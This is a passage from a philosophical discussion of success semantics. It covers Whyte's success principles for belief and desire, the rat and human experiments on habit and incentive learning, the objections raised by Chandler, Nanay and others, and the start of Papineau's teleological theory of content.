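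Both groups pressed less for the picture that now cost them money, and the size of the reduction did not differ reliably between them. A statistical analysis sorted 71 of the 107 students into a cluster that clearly adjusted. The other 36 changed less, though most of them changed in the same direction. The cluster that clearly adjusted included 40 of the 52 students with long training but only 31 of the 55 with short training, the opposite of what one would expect if practice had been turning actions into habits.

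Students with a weaker dislike of the devalued picture, relative to the other one, also tended to adjust less (a correlation of 0.32). When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier replications, they found weaker correlations, 0.20 and 0.28, between adjustment and changes in how much people liked the snacks. These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation probably does not account for all the persistence, but they cast doubt on the claim that most people had formed a habit in a day.

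People may still have habits despite these results. The same people can respond habitually when they have to answer quickly and in a goal-directed way when they have longer to prepare, so deliberation may be suppressing the habit in the slower tests. The usual tests may also be poor at detecting habits in humans. *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* reports no robust difference between groups even after prolonged training on people's own phones, and questions whether devaluation is a definitive measure. *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans* reports that another standard test, in which responding prevents the reward, has done no better.

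As the dispute about the snacks shows, persistence is evidence of habit only if the agent no longer wants the outcome. If that is in doubt, the agent could be pressing out of habit or because the experimenters failed to remove the desire. Experimenters therefore need evidence about the desire that doesn't come from the pressing itself, which they can get by asking people how much they like the food or by offering it to a rat.

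### How a thirsty rat comes to want sugar water

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that animals often have to learn that food is worth seeking when they are hungry, or drink when they are thirsty, before hunger or thirst affects their learned actions. Rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry do not immediately press less when they are no longer hungry, and rats that learned while well fed do not immediately press more when they become hungry. They adjust how much they press only after they have eaten the food in the new state.

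*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty. The rats switched at once to the action that had produced the solution only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine call this process incentive learning, in which an animal finds out how good something is in its present state by consuming it.

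Illness can work in the same way. If a rat drinks sugar solution and then falls ill, it might learn that the solution predicts illness, in which case it should work less for the solution from then on. Or the illness might leave a hidden association that makes the solution taste disgusting the next time, in which case the rat has no reason to work less until it tastes the solution again. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews several experiments that separated these possibilities by pairing the solution with illness just once. Only rats that tasted the solution again before the test pressed less for it.

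In Robert Rescorla's experiments, by contrast, rats performed the act that had earned the devalued food less often, without first tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues thought the results might differ because of how close the act was to the food. In their own earlier experiments, rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, and illness reduced the panel-pushing directly. Rescorla's apparatus had no such panel, so pressing the lever was the last step before the food.

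To test this idea, they trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two acts in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. After many sessions with water as the reward, the rats had one session with sugar solution. Half were injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately afterwards, and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the solution. The next day, with no reward available, the two groups performed the first act about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second act less. In a second experiment, every rat was injected immediately, and half then tasted the solution again while the rest tasted water. Tasting the solution reduced the first act but did not affect the second.

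So the same illness can affect one part of a sequence of actions immediately and another part only after the animal tastes the food again. Actions close to the food may depend more on cues that attract the animal directly. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review of research on wanting and liking, describes Frederick Toates's proposal that a learned cue for food motivates a hungry animal strongly and a full one much less. Earlier actions seem to depend on how good the food was when the animal last consumed it.

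The experiments with thirsty rats suggest that a need does not by itself produce a desire for what would satisfy it. Sugar solution would relieve the rats' thirst, but thirst did not motivate them to work for it until they had drunk it while thirsty. On one reading, drinking it gave them a new desire for the solution. On another, they already wanted whatever would relieve their thirst, and drinking taught them that the solution would, so they gained a belief while their desire stayed the same. The experiments with illness count against explaining the rats' behaviour by a belief that the solution predicts sickness, since rats could have acquired that belief without tasting the solution again. They do not rule out a belief about what the solution is like to drink, which a second taste would provide.

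### What stops a meal and what rewards it

Whyte's account requires a single outcome both to end a desire and to reinforce the action that led to it, but in eating these two effects come largely from different events. In a sham-feeding experiment, a tube drains the rat's stomach, so the rat tastes and swallows food that does not stay in its body. *Learning of food preferences*, a review, reports that a hungry sham-feeding rat can eat for hours without becoming full. If experimenters place a little food in its small intestine, or give it the gut hormone cholecystokinin, it stops eating and behaves like a satisfied animal.

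According to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, however, food delivered directly to the stomach does not reinforce acts unless the volumes are large, partly because it arrives too slowly to reward a particular act. Animals do still learn to prefer flavours that have been followed by energy. Some researchers take this to mean that signals from the gut are themselves rewarding. According to the review, these signals instead change how rewarding the flavour is, which fits the poor results with food sent straight to the stomach.

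Taste therefore reinforces the act but does not end hunger for long, while food in the intestine ends the meal but does little to reinforce the act. Whyte can answer that the rat wants an ordinary meal, which includes both. This is sensible, but his condition does not single out the meal. The meal together with the click of the food dispenser also includes something that ends the desire and something that reinforces the act, even though nobody thinks the rat wants the click.

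*Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet* notes that rats initially drink about as much when the liquid drains out of the stomach as when it stays there, and drink more only after repeated tests. Taste and swallowing seem to be enough to stop them at first, presumably because a full stomach has always followed. If we infer what the rat wants from what ends its drinking, we will get one answer on the first test and another a few tests later, although the more obvious change is in what the rat has learned to expect.

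### The pellet, its taste or its calories

When devaluing a food reduces lever pressing, the pressing must depend on some representation of that food. This doesn't show that the rat's desire was for that food in particular. A rat in Adams and Dickinson's experiment would press less if it had wanted sugar pellets and then stopped wanting them. It would also press less if it had wanted something good to eat all along, expected the lever to deliver sugar pellets, and discovered that they were no longer good to eat.

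Other experiments show that flavour is part of what these animals represent. The mice pressed less for a flavour after filling up on it than after filling up on another. If the two drinks were equally nourishing, calories alone can't explain the difference. When thirsty rats have learned different actions for drinks with different incidental flavours, and one flavour is later paired with illness, they also perform the action for that flavour less.

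An animal can represent a flavour because it wants the flavour, or because it uses the flavour to recognise something else it wants. An experimenter might try to find out which by removing a pellet's calories while keeping its taste the same. The rat would probably press the lever as before until it had eaten enough of the new pellets to learn the difference, and then press less. A rat that wanted calories and used the taste as a sign of them would behave this way, but so would a rat that wanted the taste and gradually stopped liking it.

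## How does Whyte's procedure get from a few desires to beliefs?

Suppose Whyte's account of basic desires works, despite the problems with cherries and corner shops. To work out everything else a person believes and wants, he still needs a rule for getting from desires to beliefs, which he takes from a remark about a chicken.

### Ramsey's chicken

The remark comes from *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Frank Ramsey's half of a symposium with G. E. Moore. In his example, a chicken avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. We can say that it believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them for this reason. Ramsey suggested that this behaviour is connected with poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. If they are harmless, the chicken misses out on food. More generally, any set of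 acts that are useful if and only if p might be called a belief that p, and the belief is true if p.

Ramsey offered this for simple beliefs like the chicken's, and then turned to the beliefs that people put into words. In 1990 Whyte extended it to all beliefs, and the resulting theory is called success semantics. He also replaced usefulness with the fulfilment of desires. Some such change was needed because whether an act is useful depends on what the creature wants. For a chicken that wanted to starve, avoiding even edible caterpillars would be useful.

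According to Whyte's success principle for beliefs, a belief is true under whatever condition would guarantee that the acts it causes fulfil the desires behind them, whichever desires it combines with. Joan believes that the chocolate is in the fridge, so she goes to the fridge when she wants some, and keeps the fridge shut when she wants to keep the dog away from the chocolate. Both acts succeed if the chocolate is in the fridge.

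This makes error easy to explain. In Shojaeenejad's example, someone sees a cat on a dark night, takes it for a dog, and offers it dog food. The offer would have succeeded if the animal had been a dog, so the belief was that it was a dog, even though a cat caused it. False beliefs can also lead to success by luck. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) mentions a traveller who thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five, and catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Whyte can allow for this because the false belief did not guarantee success.

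### Two principles and a circle

The success principle for beliefs assumes that the contents of desires are already settled. In 1991 Whyte stated a success principle for desires, under which a desire is fulfilled by whatever its acts are guaranteed to bring about if the beliefs behind them are true. Again, this covers every act the desire might cause. Joan's trip to the fridge also lets warm air into it. But the same desire could have led her to go to the shop instead, which would not warm the fridge, so warming the fridge is not what she wants.

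Each principle is reasonable, but together they are circular. We can work out Joan's beliefs from her desires and her desires from her beliefs, but so far we know neither. Suppose she goes to the fridge and takes out a packet. If we assume she wanted chocolate, it follows that she believed the packet contained chocolate, and from that belief it follows that she wanted chocolate. It is equally consistent to assume that she wanted cheese and believed the packet contained cheese. More observation would rule out some of these explanations, but a general argument from permutations suggests that others would always remain.

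Some defenders of success semantics accept the circle. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, deny that there can be an independent account of what fulfils a desire. According to Shojaeenejad, they consider the circle harmless as long as we have separate evidence about either the beliefs or the desires. Shojaeenejad objects that this turns a theory of what gives mental states their content into a rule for attributing it. The objection is fair if the aim is to naturalise content, because the separate evidence would have to be evidence of some fact about content that the theory doesn't explain.

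Whyte's own solution is that a few desires get their content in another way. As Chandler sets it out, the procedure has three steps:

1. Find the basic desires, and fix what fulfils each of them by asking what would end it and reinforce the act.
2. Take the beliefs that combine with those desires to cause acts, and use the success principle for beliefs to find what would make them true.
3. Take the remaining desires that combine with those beliefs, and use the success principle for desires to find what would fulfil them.

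In a case based on one of Shojaeenejad's, Joan has an inner state, D, that sometimes makes her look for a drink. A cherry-like taste ends D and makes her more likely to repeat whatever produced the taste, so D is a desire for that taste. When D occurs together with another state, B, she chooses the bottle with the green label and drinks from it. This is bound to give her the taste if the juice with the green label tastes of cherries, so B is the belief that it does.

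Suppose that Joan has another state, E. Together with B, it makes her buy a bottle with a green label, put it in the fridge and walk away without drinking any. If B is true, there is then cherry-flavoured juice in the fridge. There is also a green label in the fridge, but E would have made Joan buy the juice with the *red* label if she had believed that that one tasted of cherries. Given true beliefs, the common result of all these purchases is cherry-flavoured juice in the fridge, so that is what E is a desire for. We could not have learned this from the test for basic desires, since Joan may never taste the juice she bought.

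Whyte can then go round again. E helps to fix the content of a further belief, such as that a certain supermarket stocks the brand, and that belief helps to fix the content of further desires. (Chandler argues that the procedure cannot get even as far as E, because we need to know what would fulfil E before we can settle the content of B.)

Whyte could not stop at beliefs, because the test for basic desires misses many desires. If Joan wants to be cremated, she will be dead when it happens, so she will have no desire left to end and will be unable to repeat the act. The same is true if she wants her distant descendants to prosper. Worse, something else may well pass the test during her lifetime. If she signs a form at the undertaker's, stops worrying about her cremation, and becomes more inclined to go to an undertaker if the worry returns, the test would imply that she wanted a signed form.

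The success principle for desires gives a better answer. If Joan is right about what the undertaker will do with the form, signing it will lead to her cremation. If she had believed that only a letter to her daughter would have that effect, she would have written the letter. Signing the form and writing the letter have little in common except that each would lead to her cremation if the belief she acted on were true.

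### Solving for several beliefs at once

Joan's belief about the green label does not get her to the shop by itself. She also relies on beliefs about where the shop is and when it opens, and if one of these is false, she may come home with nothing even though she was right about the juice. Simon Blackburn calls this the problem of the "rubbish in her head", and it means that the truth of a single belief never guarantees success.

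Whyte replies that the success condition of an act gives the truth condition of all the beliefs behind it combined. The content of one belief is whatever is common to the success conditions of all the sets of beliefs it could belong to. Nanay (2013), in *Success Semantics: The Sequel*, describes this as using simultaneous equations, where no single equation determines an unknown but several together may.

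Suppose Joan has three states, P, Q and R, which lead her to act in different pairs depending on what she wants:

| What Joan wants | States behind the act | What she does | When the act succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | P and Q | Walks to the corner shop | The shop is a bakery and it is open |
| A recipe for bread | P and R | Phones Sam | The shop is a bakery and Sam works there |
| A chat with Sam | Q and R | Walks to the corner shop | The shop is open and Sam works there |

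P plays a part in getting the bread and the recipe, and both depend on the shop being a bakery, so P is the belief that the shop is a bakery. By the same reasoning, Q is the belief that the shop is open, and R is the belief that Sam works there.

P could still have the content "the shop is a bakery, and either it is open or Sam works there", because whenever the conditions for getting the bread or the recipe hold, either the shop is open or Sam works there. To rule out the extra clause, we need something that P would lead Joan to do even if she thought the shop was shut and had never heard of Sam, such as putting the shop on a list of the town's bakeries. Whyte's principle allows for this because it covers every set of beliefs that P could belong to, but the content of P then depends on many things that Joan will never do.

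The same method might work for beliefs far removed from action. José Luis Bermúdez objected that many of language users' beliefs have little direct contact with actions or desires. Shojaeenejad answers that even a belief about general relativity affects what people do when they want an accurate satellite position and have the right beliefs about engineering.

### Unforeseen obstacles

Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that an act can fail even if every belief behind it is true. In Nanay's example, someone wants cookies and is right about which cupboard they are in and how to get to it, but she gets none because the door is locked, a possibility that never crossed her mind. Dokic and Engel quote an example from John Perry, in which someone reaches for a glass of water where gravity is much weaker than on Earth and gets the water all over his face. It seems unlikely that everyone who reaches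 for a glass has a belief about the strength of gravity.

The objection affects the contents of beliefs as well as the claim that truth guarantees success. If a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee success, and success requires an unlocked cupboard, then the belief about the cookies is partly about the lock, gravity and every other condition that success requires.

Whyte replied that people do not act unless they believe that nothing will get in the way. In his 1997 version, this belief is specific to the act. It is the belief that if my other beliefs are true and I do this, I will get what I want. The person at the locked cupboard had a false belief of this kind, so her failure was due to error after all. It matters that the belief is specific, because a general belief that nothing will go wrong would be involved in every act, and the success conditions of all those acts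 have too little in common to give it a useful content. Mellor and Bradley take a similar view of action in *Conditionals*, where whether people act to bring something about depends on whether they think that acting will bring it about and that not acting won't.

Nanay presents Whyte with a dilemma about how to define these no-impediment beliefs. Whyte could define them as beliefs that people must have to act. But people can act without believing that nothing will stop them, as long as they don't believe that something will. Someone with a bunch of unlabelled keys will try one after another in a lock without believing of any particular key that it will turn. At most she believes that it might, and the truth of that belief doesn't guarantee success. Alternatively, Whyte could define a no-impediment belief as whatever belief would guarantee success if it and the agent's other beliefs were true.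 True beliefs then guarantee success by definition, and Nanay concludes that the principle is vacuous.

González de Prado Salas thinks it is too quick to call the principle vacuous. Even if it is trivially true of each act, we might learn the contents of the agent's other beliefs by comparing different acts, as we did with the bakery. This seems right, but it does not help in the case of the bunch of keys, and people often act with no more confidence than in that case.

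Acting on a partial belief raises another difficulty. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the example of Ida, who is 50 per cent confident of something and accepts a bet that pays her $500 if it is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Her partial belief leads her to do something that makes her money only if the belief is false. Dokic and Engel hold that the content of a partial belief is whatever would guarantee success if the agent believed it fully. This solves the problem in Ida's case, provided we can tell which full belief corresponds to her partial one without relying on the content of either.

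### Implicit beliefs and boiling water

Dokic and Engel defend the claim that truth guarantees success by arguing that agents do have beliefs about all the possible obstacles, but that most of these beliefs are implicit. They draw an analogy with knowledge. Someone who sees that it is raining is in a position to know that her eyes are in good order, even if she never thinks about them. Similarly, someone who raises a glass is in a position to know that it was not glued to the table, even if she did not check beforehand. She believes this implicitly, in the sense that her experience of raising the glass would justify the belief if she formed it.

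González de Prado Salas points out that this works only when the act succeeds, whereas Brandom's objection was about failure. If the glass is glued to the table, she does not raise it and has no experience that would justify believing it is free, so she has no false implicit belief to explain her failure. This looks decisive against implicit beliefs as Dokic and Engel define them. Dokic and Engel also suggest that people perceive what objects allow them to do, so a glued glass might falsely look liftable. That would supply a false representation when the act fails, but only in simple cases, because, as Shojaeenejad says, a shop's location does not look as if it will lead to bread.

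González de Prado Salas has a more general argument. Even if agents somehow represented the absence of every obstacle, we would still need to separate the content of each belief from these extra conditions. Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. If she wants to eat, she puts pasta in it, which works only if the pasta isn't rotten. If she wants to calibrate a thermometer, she uses the water to mark 100°C, which works even if the pasta is rotten but not if the water is too salty. By comparing the two acts, we can tell that her belief is not about the freshness of the pasta or the amount of salt. But very low air pressure would ruin both acts, because the water would boil at a much lower temperature.

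Some other use of boiling water may not depend on air pressure, but there will be other obstacles, such as someone knocking over the pot, and the cook is disposed to do only so many things with boiling water. González de Prado Salas observes that a competent person in the eleventh century might have been unable to conceive of using a chair without gravity. That person could still have beliefs about chairs, and we would not want to say that those beliefs were partly about gravity. We could consider acts that the person is not disposed to perform, but the content would then depend on which acts we added.

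We might instead discount whatever every successful act requires. Blackburn suggests something like this for oxygen and gravity, in a version of success semantics where truth explains success but does not guarantee it. González de Prado Salas replies that some conditions matter only to acts based on one sort of belief. A bird may need certain weather to catch insects in flight but not to catch worms under water, so discounting only what all its acts require would leave the weather in the content of its beliefs about insects.

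The problem is worst for creatures that do only a few things with each belief, which is awkward because success semantics seemed most plausible for chickens and infants. A defender could say that there is no fact about whether the chicken's belief is that the caterpillars are poisonous or that they are poisonous and gravity is normal. This is easier to accept about a chicken than about someone sitting on a chair in the eleventh century.

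### Raising the chance of success

Nanay gives up the claim that truth guarantees success. He also limits his theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that directly guide action, rather than trying to cover all beliefs. To pick up an apple, for example, we have to represent its location, size and weight to know which way to reach, how wide to open the hand and how hard to lift.

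Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs, because they can change while the agent's beliefs stay the same. Visitors to some science museums wear goggles that shift everything they see to the left, and try to throw a ball into a basket. They miss at first, but learn to get it in. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. While they relearn it, they see the basket in the same place and have the same beliefs about where it is, so something other than a belief must be changing to correct their aim.

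Representing the apple correctly does not guarantee that we will pick it up, because it might explode when we touch it, but it does make success more likely than representing it wrongly. Nanay requires that it do so regardless of what else is in the agent's mind. A true belief about the cookies does not meet this requirement. If someone knows that they are in the cupboard but thinks the cupboard is in the garage, being right about the cookies won't help her. Nanay's proposal is that a pragmatic representation is correct under the condition that raises the chance of success, in this demanding sense, of the act it directly guides. (He adds that the act must not be part of a larger act whose chance of success the representation also raises. Otherwise a state that guides grasping would have the content of one that guides reaching.)

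The resulting contents are rather coarse. Cary Grant was born Archibald Leach, and Nanay accepts that the state guiding a slap aimed at Grant has the same content as one guiding a slap aimed at Leach, because both represent where the man's face is, not who he is.

González de Prado Salas objects that too many conditions raise the chance of success. When a frog in the northern hemisphere shoots its tongue at a fly, it has a better chance of catching the fly if the fly is in the northern hemisphere too, but nobody thinks that this is what the frog represents. It also has a better chance if the fly is slightly to the right of where the frog is aiming than if the fly is anywhere else in the universe, because a gust of wind might blow the tongue to the right. This second example is less convincing, because if the frog's eyes work, a fly that isn't slightly to the right is probably exactly where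 the frog is aiming, which would be better for the frog. The hemisphere example doesn't have this problem.

If Nanay chose whichever condition raises the chance of success most, more conditions would have to be added, because the frog has a better chance still if the fly is where it seems to be, there is no wind and no leaf is about to fall in the way. Adding every condition of this sort would bring back the requirement that the conditions guarantee success, and it would make the frog's representation partly about the weather. Restricting the theory to normal circumstances would require a definition of "normal" that does not mention content, and Whyte could not find one for desires.

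Shojaeenejad is more optimistic and extends the weaker principle to all beliefs. The content of a set of beliefs is the condition that would raise the chance of fulfilling the desires behind the acts it causes, and the content of a single belief is whatever is common to the contents of all the sets it could belong to. A locked cupboard is no longer a counterexample, because true beliefs only have to make success more likely. But the frog's problem arises again for people. If Joan's act can succeed only if the corner shop is a bakery, she is also more likely to succeed if the shop sells food of some kind. The same is true of every such act, so we cannot tell by comparing them whether she believes that the shop is a bakery or only that it sells food.

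Whyte cannot simply fall back on Nanay's narrower theory, because Whyte's account of desires such as the desire to be cremated relies on ordinary beliefs. The pragmatic representation that guides Joan's hand as she signs at the undertaker's is about the position of the pen and the paper, and it would be the same if she were signing for a parcel.

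## Can the procedure reach the desires it was built to explain?

Whyte needed the second and third steps for desires like Joan's wish to be cremated, which the test for basic desires cannot handle. Chandler argues that the procedure never reaches these desires. Whyte's success principle for beliefs covers *any* desire that a belief could serve, so we can apply it only if we already know what would fulfil all of those desires. After the first step, we know this only for the basic ones.

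### A dilemma about the second step

Suppose first that a belief causes acts only by combining with one basic desire. We can then work out what would make the belief true, but we can't use it to assign content to any other desire, because the third step reaches a new desire only through a belief that combines with that desire.

Suppose the belief does combine with other desires. The belief could then lead us to those desires, but we can't yet say what would make it true, because the principle requires us to know what would fulfil them as well, which is what the third step was supposed to tell us. Chandler concludes that the procedure leaves the fulfilment conditions of all non-basic desires unexplained.

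Suppose the sight of a gold box on the table puts Joan into an inner state, B. She also has a basic desire, D, for the taste of chocolate. Together, B and D make her open the box and eat what is inside. She will get the taste she wants whether the box holds chocolate or a carob imitation that nobody could tell from chocolate by eating it. So B could be the belief that the box holds chocolate or the belief that it holds something that tastes of chocolate, and D gives us no reason to prefer the first. The belief that it holds Swiss chocolate would serve D too. We could assign B the least demanding of these contents, but that would be right only if nothing else Joan wants requires more.

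Another of Joan's states, F, may well require B to have a more specific content. F and B together make her wrap the box and give it to her friend Sam. If F is a desire to give Sam real chocolate, carob will not fulfil it, so B has to be the belief that the box holds chocolate. If F is a desire to give Sam something that tastes of chocolate, carob will fulfil it, and B can be a belief about taste. We can't work out what Joan believes about the box until we know what she wants to give Sam, but we were relying on that belief to work out what she wants to give him.

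This criticism seems correct if the three steps are taken in order. Starting with more basic desires doesn't help, because the same problem arises for any belief that also combines with a desire outside the starting set. A defender of Whyte has to give up either the order of the steps or the word "any".

### Provisional contents

One reply, which Chandler does not consider, is to treat the results of the second step as provisional. We would assume that B is about taste, use that assumption to work out what F is a desire for, and then correct the assumption if it no longer fits.

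Whatever content we assign to B will fit F, because we use B to decide what F is a desire for. If B is the belief that the box holds something that tastes of chocolate, then by the success principle for desires, F is a desire for whatever giving Sam the box would bring about if that belief were true. F is therefore a desire for Sam to have something that tastes of chocolate, and the truth of B guarantees that F is fulfilled. We would discover a mistake only if we could tell independently that carob leaves F unfulfilled.

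A new *basic* desire could force a correction. If carob gave Joan a stomach ache, and B made her eat from the box even when she most wanted to avoid a stomach ache, the taste of the contents would no longer be enough for success. F's acts might also have no result in common, given the provisional beliefs. We would then know that something had gone wrong, but not which belief to change. Even then, the corrections might never end, because the acts may all share an irrelevant condition, like the air pressure in González de Prado Salas's example of boiling water.

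### One solution for all the states

Chandler's dilemma depends on working out the content of one state at a time. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau proposes instead that we settle the truth conditions of all an agent's beliefs together, by solving simultaneous equations like those for Joan's beliefs about the bakery. But Papineau has already used biological purposes to settle what fulfils each desire, whereas Whyte would have to solve for the non-basic desires as well as the beliefs.

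Defining many things at once is legitimate in principle. Shojaeenejad describes a standard method, named after Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. We write down all the theory's claims about how Joan's states interact, and replace the name of each state with a variable. We then say that some states fit this pattern, and that to be the belief about the box is to occupy B's place in it. We don't have to know the content of any state beforehand.

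Shojaeenejad thinks the two success principles alone would give too thin a pattern. We would learn from them only that there are two sorts of state, which together cause behaviour that gives the second sort one property when the first sort has another. We would not learn which property is truth and which is fulfilment, or even which states are the beliefs.

Basic desires add something to this pattern. Because D is a desire for the taste of chocolate, B cannot be the belief that the box holds cheese, and so F cannot be a desire to give Sam cheese. But two solutions are left:

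| | B is the belief that | F is the desire that |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | the box holds chocolate | Sam has some chocolate |
| Second solution | the box holds something that tastes of chocolate | Sam has something that tastes of chocolate |

In both, if B is true, Joan's acts are guaranteed to fulfil D and F, and giving Sam the box brings about what F is a desire for. So a joint solution avoids Chandler's dilemma, but we can't learn from it what Joan wants.

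More behaviour does not by itself decide the matter. Suppose Joan reads the word "carob" on the bottom of the box, keeps eating from it herself, and stops giving it to Sam. This suggests that she wanted Sam to have real chocolate. But reading the label has put her into a new state, and if that state is the belief that carob makes Sam ill, her behaviour is also consistent with the second solution. We can test whether she has that belief by seeing what else the new state makes her do, but only if we know which desires it combines with to produce that behaviour.

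### Starting from sensations

Whyte could also drop the word "any" and say that what makes a belief true depends only on the *basic* desires it serves. Shojaeenejad developed a version of this proposal to answer the charge that success semantics is circular. This version starts from "immediate desires", the most familiar of which are sensory inclinations towards one's own experiences, such as a cherry-like taste.

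Immediate desires avoid the problem of the imitation cherries because the experience itself reinforces the behaviour, whatever the agent believes about it. An infant can be drawn back to a taste without having any beliefs about what it wants. Shojaeenejad imagines someone who would bet money that a certain act won't produce an experience she wants, but who will still become more inclined to repeat the act if it does. This requires whatever reinforces the behaviour to detect the desired state directly, so an immediate desire has to be for some state of the agent herself.

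One might object that a taste already represents something about the food, so the theory starts with content it has not explained. Shojaeenejad replies that immediate desires need not be for conscious experiences, because an inner state without content would work just as well. That seems fair, but salted peanuts are still a problem, and the test still doesn't settle whether a desire is for a taste or for any further brain event the taste causes.

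The rest of the construction goes up by levels:

1. An immediate desire is for whatever passes Whyte's original test for basic desires.
2. A level-1 belief is true under the condition that would make the acts it causes with immediate desires succeed.
3. A level-2 desire is for what its acts would bring about if the level-1 beliefs behind them were true.
4. A level-2 belief is true under the condition that would make the acts it causes with desires of either level succeed.

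Level-3 desires then get their content from beliefs at the first two levels, and so on without limit. (In Shojaeenejad's version, true beliefs only have to make success more likely, but it is simpler to keep to guarantees for now.)

In Joan's case, D is an immediate desire. B makes her eat from the gold box when she has D, and this succeeds if the box holds something that tastes of chocolate, so B is the level-1 belief that it does. Joan also has a level-2 desire, a state that makes her put in the cupboard whichever box she believes holds something that tastes of chocolate. As with the juice in the fridge, the content of this desire is what her acts would have in common if her level-1 beliefs were true, which is that the cupboard would contain something that tastes of chocolate.

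Once we have identified that desire, we can identify a belief that we could not have identified from D alone. One of Joan's states makes her leave an order at the shop when she wants the cupboard stocked for the weekend, but has no effect when she wants a taste of chocolate now. If leaving the order gets the cupboard stocked when and only when the shop delivers on Friday, the state is the level-2 belief that the shop delivers on Friday.

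### Do the levels escape the dilemma?

Formally, they do. B combines with the desire to stock the cupboard as well as with D, so it leads to something new. We could also work out what B was about without knowing what that further desire was for, because the rule for level-1 beliefs refers only to immediate desires.

This could be enough for the desire to be cremated. When Joan signs the form, she relies on a belief about what the undertaker will do with it. That belief could also have guided her when she arranged her aunt's funeral, and she was alive to see the results. If we can fix that belief's content from desires whose objects she could see and feel, we can use the belief to identify a desire for something that will happen after her death.

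Joan's desire to give Sam real chocolate is harder for the procedure to reach. The levels make B a belief about taste, and if F acts on B, they make F a desire for Sam to have something that tastes of chocolate. A defender could say that F acts instead on another belief of Joan's, that the box holds real chocolate. But we could identify that belief only through a desire that real chocolate would fulfil and carob would not. If F is the only such desire, we face Chandler's dilemma again, one level up.

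The problem would be solved if Joan could acquire a desire that goes beyond taste by acting only on level-1 beliefs, which are about how things look and taste. Suppose F never makes her give Sam the sweets already on the table, although she believes they taste of chocolate. Instead, it makes her find beans with a certain look, roast and grind them, and give him what she makes. If her level-1 beliefs are true, Sam ends up with something made from beans that look that way. So F is a desire for something with a particular origin, and she did not need a belief about chocolate as such to have it.

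She would still be no better off with cacao beans than with beans from some other plant that looked exactly like them. To care about the difference, she seems to need the idea that things that look and taste alike can differ underneath. Shojaeenejad suggests that beliefs about causes and essences may explain how people come to care about water itself rather than anything that looks and behaves like water, but leaves the details to later work. Without those details, the theory has not explained how Joan could have the ordinary desire for Sam to have real chocolate.

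### Results nobody wanted

Chandler's second doubt is about the success principle for desires, and it would remain even if the levels worked. If true beliefs are enough to ensure that an act brings about what the agent wants, they will sometimes ensure that it brings about much else too. If Joan is right about the undertaker, signing the form will lead to her cremation, but also to the release of some carbon dioxide, which she doesn't want.

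The principle excludes side effects that only some of the acts caused by the desire would have, such as warming the fridge. Carbon dioxide is a harder case, because every cremation she is likely to arrange will produce it. Whyte can reply, though Chandler does not discuss this, that the principle also covers what she would do if her beliefs were different. If she believed that a new kind of crematorium captured all the gas, she would sign its form just as readily, and if that belief were true, the cremation would release none. So not all the acts her desire could cause would release the gas.

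This reply works for side effects that the agent can imagine doing without. But an agent may have no dispositions concerning something she can't conceive of, as with González de Prado Salas's eleventh-century chairs. A villager of that time could want to boil water without any concept of the carbon dioxide his fire gives off, and it is hard to say what he would do if he believed a fire gave off none.

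The principle looks only at the results of an agent's own acts, so those results always include her contribution, however much we vary her beliefs. Suppose Joan wants the war to end and doesn't care who ends it. Her desire might make her write to a newspaper, give money, or keep quiet if she thinks that would help more. In each case, if her beliefs are true, the war ends *and she has helped to end it*. Taken literally, the principle implies that if the war ends without her help, her desire is not fulfilled. Whyte would need a way to remove her contribution from the content of this desire but leave it in the desire of someone who wants to be the one who brings peace.

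Shojaeenejad's weaker principle counts even more things as desired. If a desire is for whatever the acts it prompts make more likely, then Joan's desire to give Sam chocolate is also a desire for him to have toothache, since every gift of chocolate makes toothache a little more likely. The mistake would spread to higher levels, because the desires at each level help to determine the beliefs at that level, and those beliefs help to determine the desires above them.

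## Is a desire for whatever it was selected to bring about?

Whyte needed three steps because his test for basic desires covers so few of the things people want. David Papineau rejected that test and proposes one meant to cover every desire. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a desire is fulfilled by whatever effect it has the biological purpose of producing. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, Joan's desire for chocolate has many effects, but only some help explain why people have desires like hers.

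### Purposes without a designer

Papineau defines purpose by history. The purpose of A is to do B if and only if A is present now because some past selection process favoured things that do B. This definition doesn't rely on anyone's intentions, whose content the theory would still have to explain. Suppose people can want sweet food because ancestors who wanted it ate more of it and left more descendants. Then the purpose of that desire is to get sweet food. Joan's trip also warms the fridge, but that isn't the purpose of her desire, because warming fridges didn't help her ancestors leave more descendants.

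On this definition, a thing can have a purpose that it can't achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that Larry Wright's earlier definition did not allow for this. Wright held that the function of X is Z if and only if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. The first condition implies that a diseased pineal gland that can't release the hormone melatonin does not have the function of releasing it. Karen Neander's 1991 definition depends only on an organ's history. An organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that made the animal's ancestors fitter and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that type of organ.

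On this theory, a desire can be for something it rarely brings about, provided that such desires succeeded often enough in the past to affect selection. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, although fertilising eggs is what they are for. The theory therefore avoids the problem that Russell's had with desires that usually fail.

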